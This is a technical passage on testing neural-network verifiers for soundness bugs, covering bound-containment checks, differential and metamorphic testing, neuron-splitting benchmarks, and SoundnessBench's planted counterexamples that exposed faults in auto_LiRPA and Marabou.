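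An input violates the bound on the margin only if the sum of the |xᵢ| exceeds 9.8r. For a uniformly random input, let uᵢ = 1 − |xᵢ|/r be the share of the radius by which coordinate i falls short of the edge. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and they must add up to less than 0.2. The probability is

0.2¹⁰ / 10! ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 3 in 100 trillion. At a million runs per second, a tester would need more than three years for a 95% chance of seeing one violation. Yet any corner of the region, meaning an input with every coordinate at r or −r, exposes the fault immediately.

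That tiny probability applies to a tester who checks only the margin. The line for a single ReLU fails whenever its own coordinate is within 2% of the edge, regardless of the other nine. The chance of at least one such failure among the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the tool stores a numerical upper bound for each ReLU instead of a line, the chance is about 10%.

| Coordinates | Chance that a random input violates the bound on the margin | Chance that it violates at least one ReLU's line |
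|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,250 | 4% |
| 3 | 1 in 28,000 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 in 12 million | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 35 trillion | 18% |

With more coordinates, the fault becomes almost impossible to see at the output but easier to see at the ReLUs. Checking every line of fifteen random runs gives a 95% chance of finding it.

Testing corners does not always work either. Every corner reveals the error here because the margin depends only on the magnitude of each coordinate. But if a neuron computes x₁ + … + x₁₀ and the verifier's upper bound is 2% too low, only one of the 1,024 corners violates it. For an image with thousands of inputs, a guess has almost no chance of finding the right corner.

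A tester can use gradients to search for an input that violates a computed bound. The tester picks a neuron and one of its bounds, then moves the input in the direction that brings the neuron's value closer to crossing that bound. This is PGD applied to a bound instead of a property. The table gives the chance of success per attempt on four faults, with the gradient search starting from a random input. All coordinates range over [−1, 1], and the tester checks only the value named in the row.

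| Value and faulty bound | Random input | Random corner | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minus the sum of ten sizes \|xᵢ\|, lower bound −1.8 (true minimum −2) | 1 in 35 trillion | Always | Nearly always |
| x₁ + … + x₁₀, upper bound 9.8 (true maximum 10) | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 1 in 1,024 | Nearly always |
| 0.8 − \|x\|, upper bound 0.7 (true maximum 0.8) | 10% | Never | Nearly always |
| ReLU(x − 0.9), upper bound 0.05 (true maximum 0.1) | 2.5% | 50% | 5% |

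Corners miss the largest value in the third row because it is in the middle of the region. Gradient search does badly in the last row because the neuron outputs 0 for every x below 0.9, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in. A sensible tester uses all three kinds of input and spends most of the effort on gradient search when the network is large.

Recording how far a value crosses a bound is also useful, because the distance can suggest the cause. A violation of 2% at one neuron suggests a slightly wrong constant, while a violation many times the width of the bounds suggests a wrong sign or a misread layer. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a related quantity to score candidate transformers. When a candidate is unsound, a solver returns counterexamples, and a cost function uses them to compute how far the candidate is from being sound.

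Even a good search can miss errors at neurons deep in the network, because their computed bounds are often much wider than the range of values they actually take. A ReLU rule that fails only near the ends of the computed range may never fail on a real run of that network, but the same code could falsely return "verified" on another.

Testing the rule without a network avoids this problem. The tester calls the verifier's ReLU code on an interval such as [−1, 1], applies ReLU to numbers drawn from that interval, and checks that each result lies within the bounds returned. Three numbers (−1, 0 and 1) are enough to expose both faulty lines in this section. Such tests are fast enough to run on millions of intervals, including awkward ones that end at 0 or contain a single point. They still check only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof of the kind in *Automated Verification of Soundness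 of DNN Certifiers* (2025) covers every network within stated size limits.

### Faults that leave every bound correct

A verifier can give a false "verified" even when every bound it computes is correct. Another of Zhou and colleagues' planted bugs randomly drops some of the pieces that branch and bound creates. Suppose the verifier splits the small example at r = 1 into four pieces of width 0.5 and loses the two outer ones. Interval bounds on the two inner pieces correctly give a margin of at least 0.3, so the verifier reports "verified". The containment check passes because the lost pieces have no bounds to check.

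The tester can catch this by also checking that every sampled input belongs to at least one piece that the verifier settled. The input 0.9 belongs to none. If the tool splits by whether particular ReLUs are on or off, the tester can read their states from the sampled run. The check works almost as well in high dimension. If the tool loses each new piece with probability 1%, an input whose piece should be ten splits deep has a 9.6% chance of having been lost at one of those splits. The check does require the tool to record its splits.

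Constraint-based verifiers need another version of the check, because they may pass the whole problem to a solver without computing any bounds. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) uses a closely parallel check, though for computer networks rather than neural ones. Its verifier describes a network's possible routing behaviour as logical constraints. To test it, the researchers take the routes that a separate program computes for one specific environment and use a solver to check whether the constraints allow exactly those routes, down to attributes such as the next hop. If they do not, the verifier has ruled out routing behaviour that occurs.

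For a neural network, the tester would fix the input to a sampled value and check whether the constraints allow the outputs that the network produced. This tests the constraints but gives the solver a very easy problem. Leaving the input free makes the problem harder. If a sampled run has a margin of 0.4, the tester can ask the solver for any input in the region with a margin of 0.4 or less. The sampled input is one, so an answer of "infeasible" must be wrong.

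This question resembles the real one, which is whether the margin can be 0 or less, but the tester can use it even when the property holds. Anyone could have tried it on the 2023 vision transformers. It might have revealed Marabou's fault without a counterexample to the original properties, although Gurobi could have answered this easier question correctly, and the test would then have missed the fault.

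### Comparing one abstraction with another

Many verifiers implement more than one abstraction. PyRAT, for example, has intervals, zonotopes and a version of DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds. A tester can run several on the same instance and compare the bounds. All sound bounds contain the true range, so any two must overlap. If one abstraction puts the margin above 1.8 and another below 0.8, at least one is wrong.

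This happens in the small example if a programmer mistypes the plus in the sound line as a minus, giving x/2 − 1/2. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) describes an experiment with deliberate errors of this kind, such as swapping plus and minus or lower and upper bounds. Its automatic prover detected the unsoundness for every type of network operation tried.

If the tester can run the network, checking that two computed intervals overlap adds nothing to checking that each contains the sampled outputs. When the intervals are disjoint, the output of any sampled run falls outside at least one of them and shows which bound is wrong. The overlap check is useful only on pieces for which the tester has no input, and a failure there is ambiguous because splitting by ReLUs can create pieces that contain no inputs, where contradictory bounds are correct.

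A stronger test is to check whether the bounds of the more precise abstraction lie inside those of the less precise one. However, one abstraction is rarely more precise than another everywhere. The usual zonotope rule replaces ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] with x/2 + 1/4, plus or minus 1/4. The table shows the results of this rule in the small example at r = 1, along with those of the faulty line x/2 + 1/4, which a programmer would get by forgetting the "plus or minus 1/4".

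| | Bounds on ReLU(x) | Bounds on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [−0.2, 0.8] |
| Intervals | [0, 1] | [−1.2, 0.8] |
| Zonotope | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.2, 0.8] |
| Faulty line | [0, 0.75] | [0.3, 0.8] |

Both implementations are correct, even though the zonotope bounds are wider than the interval bounds at the ReLU and narrower at the margin. A test that required nested bounds at every layer would wrongly report a bug.

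DeepPoly can give looser bounds than interval analysis, even at the output. When a ReLU's input x can be negative or positive, DeepPoly uses either 0 or x as the lower bound, whichever encloses the smaller area. On [−1, 2] it uses x, which can be as low as −1, whereas interval analysis gives 0. For the margin ReLU(x) + 0.5 on the same interval, interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the property, while DeepPoly gives −0.5 and returns "unknown". Implementations that keep the tighter of the two bounds at each neuron avoid this.

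One abstraction's bounds are guaranteed to lie within another's only in limited cases. A zonotope represents additions and multiplications by constants exactly, so before the first ReLU its bounds must lie within the interval bounds. A tool that stores the intersection of two abstractions must also return bounds at least as narrow as those from either one alone.

When a guaranteed order fails, there is a bug, but it may not be a soundness bug. The looser abstraction's bounds may be too narrow, which is unsound, or the tighter one's may be too wide, which only makes them less useful. Ordering tests can miss a tighter abstraction whose bounds are too narrow. The faulty line in the table lies inside all the other bounds, so it passes every ordering test and looks like the best abstraction. Tighter abstractions usually have more complicated rules, so bugs seem most likely in the abstractions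 that ordering tests check least well.

Comparison is more useful for deciding where to search. If one abstraction gives a much tighter bound on a neuron than the others, the tester can aim the gradient search at that neuron. In the table, this leads to x = 1 or x = −1, where the margin is −0.2 but the faulty line gives a lower bound of 0.3.

Agreement between abstractions in one tool, like agreement between tools that share a library, is weak evidence because the results depend on shared code. Even separately written abstractions rely on the same code to read the network and the property. If that code misreads the padding of a convolution, the intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds will all be computed for the same wrong network, and may agree. Running the original file in ONNX Runtime can still reveal the error by producing outputs outside all of their bounds.

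### Earlier tests of static analysers, and ACT

The method comes from work on static analysers, which infer facts about programs without running them. Many use abstractions such as intervals, and their developers had the same problem of checking the results. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) cites earlier research on automatically testing implementations of numerical abstractions and on testing static analysers with randomly generated programs.

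*Checkification* (2025) describes an approach very close to the containment check. It turns the facts an analyser has inferred into checks inside the analysed program, then runs the program to see whether any check fails. The experiments revealed a good number of bugs, of quite different kinds. The bugs were in experimental and partly finished abstractions, such as an implementation of polyhedra, and none were in the most mature ones. This is encouraging for anyone testing a verifier that has nothing to compare it with, because such a verifier tends to contain a lot of new code.

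The causes fell into five classes: the implementation of the abstraction, the algorithms that repeat an analysis until it stabilises, inconsistent interpretations of the language, the code that inserts the checks, and third-party libraries. Most neural networks have no loops, so these repeating algorithms matter less for them. The other classes have counterparts in neural-network verifiers, including ONNX operators that two programs interpret differently and external solvers such as Gurobi. Like the errors in inserted checks, a failed containment check can also be the tester's mistake, such as matching a value with the wrong neuron's bounds.

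At least one neural-network verifier, ACT, now has this check built in. According to the ACT team's description, reprinted by Ladner and colleagues, the tool compares sampled runs with its abstract bounds to detect unsoundness in verifier implementations. The description cites *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency*, a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, who is also one of ACT's two developers.

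ACT still had ten incorrect results in the 2026 competition, three of them on ACAS Xu. The check may not have missed a bad bound, because a result also counts as incorrect when the organisers reject a claimed counterexample, and no check on bounds would catch that. Three other tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances without a penalty, each verifying 139 and falsifying 47. ACT correctly falsified 46, so, borderline cases aside, at most one of its three errors there can be a false verification, and at least two must be rejected counterexamples.

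Such a check could be most informative for ACT's 200 unrefuted "verified" verdicts on the vision transformers. Comparing ACT's bounds, layer by layer, with the values from gradient-guided runs through the two networks could expose a faulty bound even if all 200 properties hold.

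## Comparing verdicts across tools and across equivalent problems

The containment check needs the verifier's intermediate bounds, which a closed-source tool may not expose. A tester who sees only verdicts can still look for contradictions between them, either by running several tools on the same instance (differential testing) or by running one tool on several instances whose correct answers are related in a known way (metamorphic testing).

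*DeepEvolution* (2019) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Since sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, which can be detected without knowing the correct value. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes such relations as a replacement for the test oracle. They replace it only partially, because a program that returns 0 for every input would pass the sine test.

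### Which contradictions are decisive

With three possible verdicts, many disagreements between tools are harmless.

| One verdict | The other verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Falsified, with a valid counterexample | The "verified" verdict is false |
| Verified | Falsified, but the counterexample is invalid | The tool that reported "falsified" has a bug, and the "verified" verdict remains untested |
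| Verified | Unknown | Nothing about soundness |
| Falsified, with a valid counterexample | Unknown | Nothing about soundness, but if the undecided tool is supposed to be complete and stopped before the time limit, it has a completeness bug |
| Verified | Verified | Weak support, and weaker still if the tools share code |

If one tool returns "verified" and another returns "unknown", the difference can look suspicious, but the verdicts do not contradict each other. This is the usual result when a new tool outperforms older ones. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for cGAN, a benchmark of 21 instances on image-generating networks, SobolBox has nine "verified" verdicts that nobody refuted. α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, verified only eight instances, so SobolBox verified at least one that α,β-CROWN did not. SobolBox also received two penalties on the same benchmark.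 Even so, the mismatch proves nothing about that instance and is only a reason to search longer for a counterexample there.

### DeepGalaxy and the odd one out

In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) made an early attempt to automate differential testing of neural-network verifiers, which they described as the first. Their program starts from one network and one property, changes one or the other at random, and gives the result to every verifier.

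DeepGalaxy can change the network in five ways: add random noise to the weights, shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, flip the sign of the value entering its activation function, or swap two neurons in a layer. It can change the specification in four ways: add a random value to a constant, subtract a random value from one, remove a constant, or swap two constants. For example, it might raise the radius of a robustness property from 0.1 to 0.15. If the verifiers agree on the new instance, DeepGalaxy adds it to the pool from which it draws later ones.

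Xie and Zhang tested Marabou, ERAN and Neurify, starting from a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. A round of testing took 39.6 seconds on average. They reported two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. The developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one of them. The Marabou and Neurify bugs were still unconfirmed when the paper appeared.

That's a modest result, and it is weak evidence about soundness. DeepGalaxy also counts crashes as bugs, and the paper doesn't report how many of the five bugs were crashes or whether any was a false verification.

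The method also has a weak rule for deciding who is wrong. If one verifier's answer differs from all the others, DeepGalaxy reports a bug in that verifier. This can fail in several ways:

- **Shared faults.** If several tools are wrong because of a library they share, such as auto_LiRPA, the rule blames the one tool that found a real counterexample, just as majority voting would.
- **Incomplete tools.** Xie and Zhang themselves describe ERAN as fast but not complete. If Marabou and Neurify verify a property and ERAN can't decide, ERAN is the odd one out without having made a mistake. The published algorithm reports a bug whenever two results differ, and the paper doesn't explain how it treats "unknown". The authors did inspect the findings by hand, which may have removed such cases.
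- **Too few tools.** With two tools there is no majority, and with one there is nothing to compare.

Checking the counterexample fixes the problem with shared faults, and ignoring "unknown" verdicts fixes the problem with incomplete tools. Neither helps if only one tool accepts the instance.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes tests of general software verifiers on 912 neural-network instances. One verifier, CBMC, gave 121 wrong verdicts. Researchers in software verification usually validate a verdict by having an ensemble of specialised verifiers check the proof. The researchers who ran these tests decided against this because the ensemble could also be wrong, and scored the tools only against answers they already knew.

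### Relations that need only one tool

DeepGalaxy's changes usually alter the function the network computes, so the correct answer for the new instance is unknown. A tester can instead choose changes with predictable effects. For example, swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.

| Change | Effect on the correct answer | When "unknown" is legitimate |
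|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons in a layer, together with their weights | None | The verifier splits cases in a different order and runs out of time |
| Multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c > 0, and divide its outgoing weights by c | None | Rarely, since most bounds scale along with the neuron, but the verifier may choose different splits |
| Replace a neuron with several that together compute the same value | None | Often, because the bounds usually become looser |
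| Permute the inputs in both the network and the specification | None | The verifier splits the inputs in a different order |
| Shrink the region | A true property stays true, but a false one may become true | Always allowed, though odd if the verifier had verified the larger region |
| Weaken the property, for example from h(x) > 0 to h(x) > −0.1 | Same as for shrinking the region | Always allowed, though odd if the verifier had verified the stronger property |

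For the first four changes, a verdict may move between "unknown" and either "verified" or "falsified", but it must never move between "verified" and "falsified". For the last two, "verified" must not become "falsified", but the reverse is allowed.

The relations test different parts of the verifier's code. Permuting the inputs is a good test of how the verifier reads the property file, because a verifier that matches a range with the wrong input will probably give inconsistent answers. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have 120 possible orders. Convolutional image networks allow far fewer permutations because their filters depend on which pixels are neighbours.

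Some rewritings also let a tester use a second tool that couldn't handle the original network. Bright, for instance, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, so it can't handle a network that takes the larger of two values. But max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a tester can rewrite that operation in a form Bright accepts. This makes differential testing possible, as long as the rewriting is correct. Softmax and sine can't be rewritten exactly in this way, because ReLU networks can compute only piecewise linear functions.

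### A worked example

In the small example, the margin is h(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At radius 1 the property is false, since the margin at x = 1 is −0.2. Scaling both neurons by 4 gives

h′(x) = 0.8 − ¼ ReLU(4x) − ¼ ReLU(−4x),

which is the same function.

On an interval [−u, u], the correct upper line for ReLU(z) is z/2 + u/2. Suppose the programmer wrote z/2 + 1/2, which is right for u = 1 and wrong for any larger u. The tester switches off the opening attack and runs both versions.

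On the original network, u is 1 and the line is correct. The verifier computes a lower bound of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is inconclusive, so it splits the region at zero. On the right half, the margin is 0.8 − x. The verifier finds the margin's minimum at x = 1 and reports "falsified" with that input.

On the rescaled network, the inputs to the ReLUs range over [−4, 4]. The faulty line for ReLU(4x) is 2x + 1/2, and a quarter of that is x/2 + 1/8. The two terms add up to at most 1/4, so the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.55 and reports "verified". The tester runs the rescaled network on x = 1 and gets a margin of −0.2, which proves the verdict wrong without using any other tool.

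The same test misses the fault if the error grows with the interval. If the programmer wrote z/2 + u/4, the lower bound on the original network is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The rescaled network gives the same bound, because the next layer divides the larger error by 4. The verifier wrongly reports "verified" both times.

A change that loosens the bounds can expose this second fault. The tester adds two more neurons that both compute ReLU(x), then adds one neuron's output to the margin and subtracts the other's. The two cancel, so the function stays the same, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately doesn't account for this. With 0 as the lower line for the added neuron and x/2 + 1/4 as the faulty upper line for the subtracted one, the bound on the margin becomes 0.05 − x/2, which falls to −0.45 at x = 1. The verifier can no longer stop at the wrong proof, so it splits at zero and finds the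 counterexample, which contradicts its earlier verdict.

All these relations can reveal a false verification only when at least one version yields a counterexample. The tester can then use that counterexample, reordering its coordinates where necessary, to refute "verified" on every equivalent version. If a verifier reports "verified" or "unknown" on every version, the tester finds no contradiction and learns little.

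### Neuron-splitting

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that systematically makes an instance harder without changing its answer. A ReLU neuron is easy to handle if its input never changes sign on the region, because it then either passes its input on unchanged or always returns 0, and the verifier has no cases to split. ReluSplitter replaces such a stable neuron with a group that includes unstable ones.

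In the paper's example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. A neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), whose input ranges from 3 to 7 and is therefore always positive. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
- b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
- m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the original neuron returns 4. In the new version, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so m is also 4. At the upper ends of the ranges, the original returns 7, and in the new version a is 2.5 and b is 0, so m is also 7. In general, a and b are never both positive, and whichever is positive equals the distance between the original neuron's output and the offset.

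Both a and b can now be on or off, so the example network has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 possible on/off cases instead of 4. Simple intervals still put m between 3 and 7. But a verifier that uses linear bounds now has only lower and upper bounds for the neuron instead of the exact formula x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The full method also multiplies the inputs of a and b by constants of opposite sign and undoes this in m. Li and Nguyen prove that the result is exact for every choice of constants and offset. ReluSplitter uses auto_LiRPA to find the range from which it picks the offset. A fault in that step couldn't change the correct answer, and at worst the new neurons would be stable.

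The experiments covered 350 instances from four competition benchmarks, and verifiers could solve all the instances fairly quickly. For each instance, Li and Nguyen also built a control network of the same size and structure but without the added instability. The table shows the results for split networks on MNIST_FC, a set of 41 digit-classification instances. A slowdown of 1 means that the verifier took twice as long as on the original network.

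| Verifier | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11.61 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Marabou | 5.59 | 0.72 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 5.39 | 0.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 6.49 | 3.73 | 1 |

The low medians show that splitting barely affected many of the easier instances, while a few became far harder. Extra size explains only part of the effect. On MNIST_FC, the controls had mean slowdowns between −0.23 and 0.58. On a benchmark of residual image networks, however, α,β-CROWN's mean slowdown was 6.23 on the split networks and 3.05 on the controls, so about half of it came from the changed structure alone. Li and Nguyen also reran 55 split image instances that had timed out, with a limit of 20 minutes, and only seven became solvable.

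No verifier reported "verified" on one version of an instance and "falsified" on another, which is the important result for soundness. However, nnenum sometimes crashed on split networks after solving both the original and the control, which suggests a bug, but not one that makes the verifier unsound.

The absence of contradictions is encouraging, but it's hard to say how strong this evidence is because Li and Nguyen don't report how many of the 350 instances had a counterexample. Attacks run at the start may also have settled those instances in every version, so rerunning the instances without the attacks would be a much better test.

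### Where the original answer comes from

The benchmarks that Li and Nguyen describe as having verifiable ground truth have it only if the original instance does. Troxell and colleagues note that the approach takes its labels from the input benchmark. If every verifier wrongly reported "verified" on the original, the split version has the same false label, and a tool that finds a real counterexample will appear wrong until somebody checks the counterexample.

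The risk of a wrong label lies mostly with originals that verifiers have reported as "verified", because those labels are only as trustworthy as the verifiers. If an original has a valid counterexample, its label is certain, and the tester can confirm it on the split network by running the same input. One such instance can produce thousands of others with known answers, although these are far from independent tests.

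Rounding adds a smaller risk, because the proof of exactness assumes real-number arithmetic. Li and Nguyen choose scaling constants that avoid large rounding errors, but the answer to an instance very close to the critical radius could still change. For the simple rescaling in the worked example, powers of two are the safest constants, since multiplying by them normally causes no rounding. The rewriting program may also have bugs, so a tester should run the old and new networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

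The competition has used ReluSplitter since at least 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks. The 2026 version has 120 instances, some on original networks and some on split ones, and allows three times as long for the split ones. Having both kinds of network makes it a ready-made metamorphic test. But the scoring rules treat each instance separately, so they don't connect one tool's counterexample on an original network with another tool's "verified" on the split version. Running every valid counterexample on all the related networks would take almost no computation and could expose false verifications that now earn 10 points.

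### How much metamorphic testing has been done

Very little work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply metamorphic testing systematically to neural-network verifiers. Li and Nguyen's comparison of original and split instances comes closest, though they designed it mainly to measure difficulty. Most work that combines metamorphic testing with neural networks tests the networks themselves. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes a typical case from 2018, in which researchers changed the weather in road scenes and checked that a driving network's output stayed the same.

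The idea is better established for the logic solvers that some verifiers depend on. Xie and Zhang cite Yinyang, a program that tests solvers such as Z3 by fusing pairs of formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, so the tester knows what the solver should answer. Nothing about neural networks seems to rule out the same approach. Each rewriting in this section takes a few lines of code and works on a verifier that has no competitors, so the lack of published results is probably due to a lack of attempts.

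## Test problems whose correct answer is known in advance

A metamorphic test can reveal a false verification only if the verifier finds a counterexample on at least one version of the problem. A tester can avoid this dependence by building a problem whose answer is known. Planting a counterexample in the network can reveal that the verifier wrongly reports a property as verified. The tester can also design the network so that a short proof shows the property holds, and then check whether the verifier wrongly reports a violation.

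| What the tester knows | Verifier reports "verified" | Verifier reports "falsified" | Verifier reports "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample exists | False verification | Correct, if its counterexample is valid | No information about soundness |
| The property holds | Correct | False falsification | Failure to decide |

Problems with planted counterexamples test soundness more directly than problems whose property holds, which cannot expose a false verification because "verified" is always the right answer to them. Their labels are also easier to trust, since anyone can confirm a planted counterexample by running the network on it. Trusting the label "holds" means trusting a proof and the program that turned the construction into a network file.

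### Logic formulas written as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from random logic formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

Kaulen and colleagues describe networks with one hidden layer, which has one neuron per clause and two per variable. One encoding that fits this description represents true as 1 and false as 0. ReLU(b − a − c) is then 1 if the clause "a or not b or c" is false, and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

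But the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 would make all the clause terms zero. A second output rules this out by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

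The benchmark's labels come from logic problems with known solutions, so they don't depend on any neural-network verifier. But the benchmark tests only ReLU and fully connected layers.

### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

SoundnessBench covers more types of layer. Zhou and colleagues train networks to misclassify one chosen input in a region but resist attacks everywhere else in it. That input has to be hard to find, because otherwise the attack that the verifier runs first would find it and the proof code would never run.

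For each network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 random starting inputs, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and give each one a random label from two classes. The regions around them must not overlap.
2. For ten of the 20, pick a random counterexample in which every coordinate has moved by 98% to 100% of the radius. This puts it close to a corner of the region.
3. Train the network for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) on the sum of two losses, one that creates the counterexamples and one that hides them.
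4. Attack each region much harder than during training, and discard every planted counterexample whose region an attack breaks.

The first loss depends on the margin g, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one at the planted input. The loss is max(0, g + 0.01), so training lowers g only until it reaches −0.01. Training with the usual classification loss would keep increasing the error, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large error makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

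The second loss, adversarial training, conflicts with the first. In every epoch, PGD searches all 20 regions for inputs that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, and the procedure then trains the network to classify them correctly. When trained on only the newest attacks, the network kept losing its resistance to earlier ones, so the procedure trains on the attacks from the last 300 epochs together.

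Both devices made a large difference. On four small convolutional networks, each trained with five random seeds, the margin loss raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from 0.7 to about 7.4 out of ten. Keeping attacks from only one or ten epochs produced no hidden counterexamples.

The final filter runs PGD from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps from each, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The trained networks misclassified all 260 planted inputs. The filter removed 54, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples for the benchmark's 26 networks.

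Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input on two networks. The mean distance was 0.00026 in regions of radius 0.5 on one network, and 0.00073 in regions of radius 0.2 on the other. This closeness helps keep the counterexamples hidden from attacks.

The other 260 instances have no planted counterexample, but nobody has proved that their properties hold. They are included so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample. A "verified" verdict on one of them is as hard to check as one on any other benchmark.

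### The false verifications it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both with splitting on neurons and with splitting on inputs. The table converts their published percentages into counts. It omits PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, which had no false verifications.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
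|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
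| Total | 206 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 29 |

The percentages are based on very different numbers of instances. In the first row, the published rate of 100% for all four configurations of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is based on one instance, while Marabou's 100% in the tanh row is based on ten. For another average-pooling network, the published rate is 0% for every tool, but the filter had removed all ten of its planted counterexamples, leaving none to test.

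Averaging over networks causes a similar problem. According to the published averages, α,β-CROWN with input splitting falsified 65% of the planted instances on the sigmoid networks. One of those networks has one hidden counterexample and the other has ten, so the average can be 65% only if the verifier falsified one out of one and three out of ten. Across both networks, it falsified four out of 11, or 36%.

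α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average inside the window at each position. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it didn't, the library produced unsound bounds without any warning.

This assumption can make bounds too narrow. For example, with four inputs between −1 and 1 and a window of width three that moves one place at a time, the outputs are (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/3. Their sum can be as high as 2 because x₂ and x₃ appear in both outputs. A calculation that lets each input affect only one window would give at most 4/3. If the property is that the sum stays below 1.5, the verifier would wrongly report the property as proved.

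With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly verified the same ten instances, so comparing their results would not have revealed the fault. The planted counterexamples showed that both were wrong, so no third tool was needed. Zhou and colleagues passed their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the library.

The cause of Marabou's 29 false verifications was still unknown when Zhou and colleagues wrote, although Marabou's developers suspected Gurobi. On the two vision transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou verified 19 of the 20 instances with planted counterexamples and all 20 ordinary ones. It seems to have verified these networks almost regardless of whether the property held. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none of the 40 instances, so ranking the tools by number of instances verified would have put the faulty one far ahead.

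Marabou's 2024 version had no false verifications, but this doesn't show that the fault was gone, because it didn't support the vision transformers and verified none of the ordinary tanh instances.

Other results with no false verifications are also weaker evidence of soundness than they seem. PyRAT had no false verifications on average pooling, but it also verified none of the 40 ordinary instances there. α,β-CROWN verified no ordinary instance of the tanh networks or the vision transformers, so the 38 planted counterexamples in those networks test its proofs very little.

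When a tool failed on a network, it often failed on all or nearly all of that network's instances, so the 206 instances are far from independent tests. If a tool were always either right or wrong on a whole network, passing SoundnessBench would amount to passing 25 tests, and the 95% upper limit on the tool's failure rate would be 11% rather than 1.4%.

### How large a fault must be before SoundnessBench catches it

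Zhou and colleagues tested the benchmark's sensitivity by putting two kinds of bug into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and searching for the smallest version of each bug that led to a false verification.

The first bug makes the radius and the intermediate bounds too small. A parameter α, unrelated to the one in the name α,β-CROWN, sets the size of the fault. The radius shrinks from ε to (1 − α)ε. Each interval [l, u] inside the network moves towards c, the neuron's value at the starting input, and becomes

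[l + α(c − l), u + α(c − u)].

If a neuron has the bounds [−1, 3] and its value c at the starting input is 0, then α = 0.26 shrinks the bounds to [−0.74, 2.22]. At α = 1, only c would be left.

The second bug randomly drops a share β of the new pieces that branch and bound creates. The table gives the smallest fault that produced at least one false verification, first for α,β-CROWN and then for NeuralSAT.

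| Network | Smallest α caught | Smallest β caught |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.2, 25 inputs | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
| Radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Radius 0.5, 25 inputs | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| Radius 0.5, 75 inputs | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.44 |

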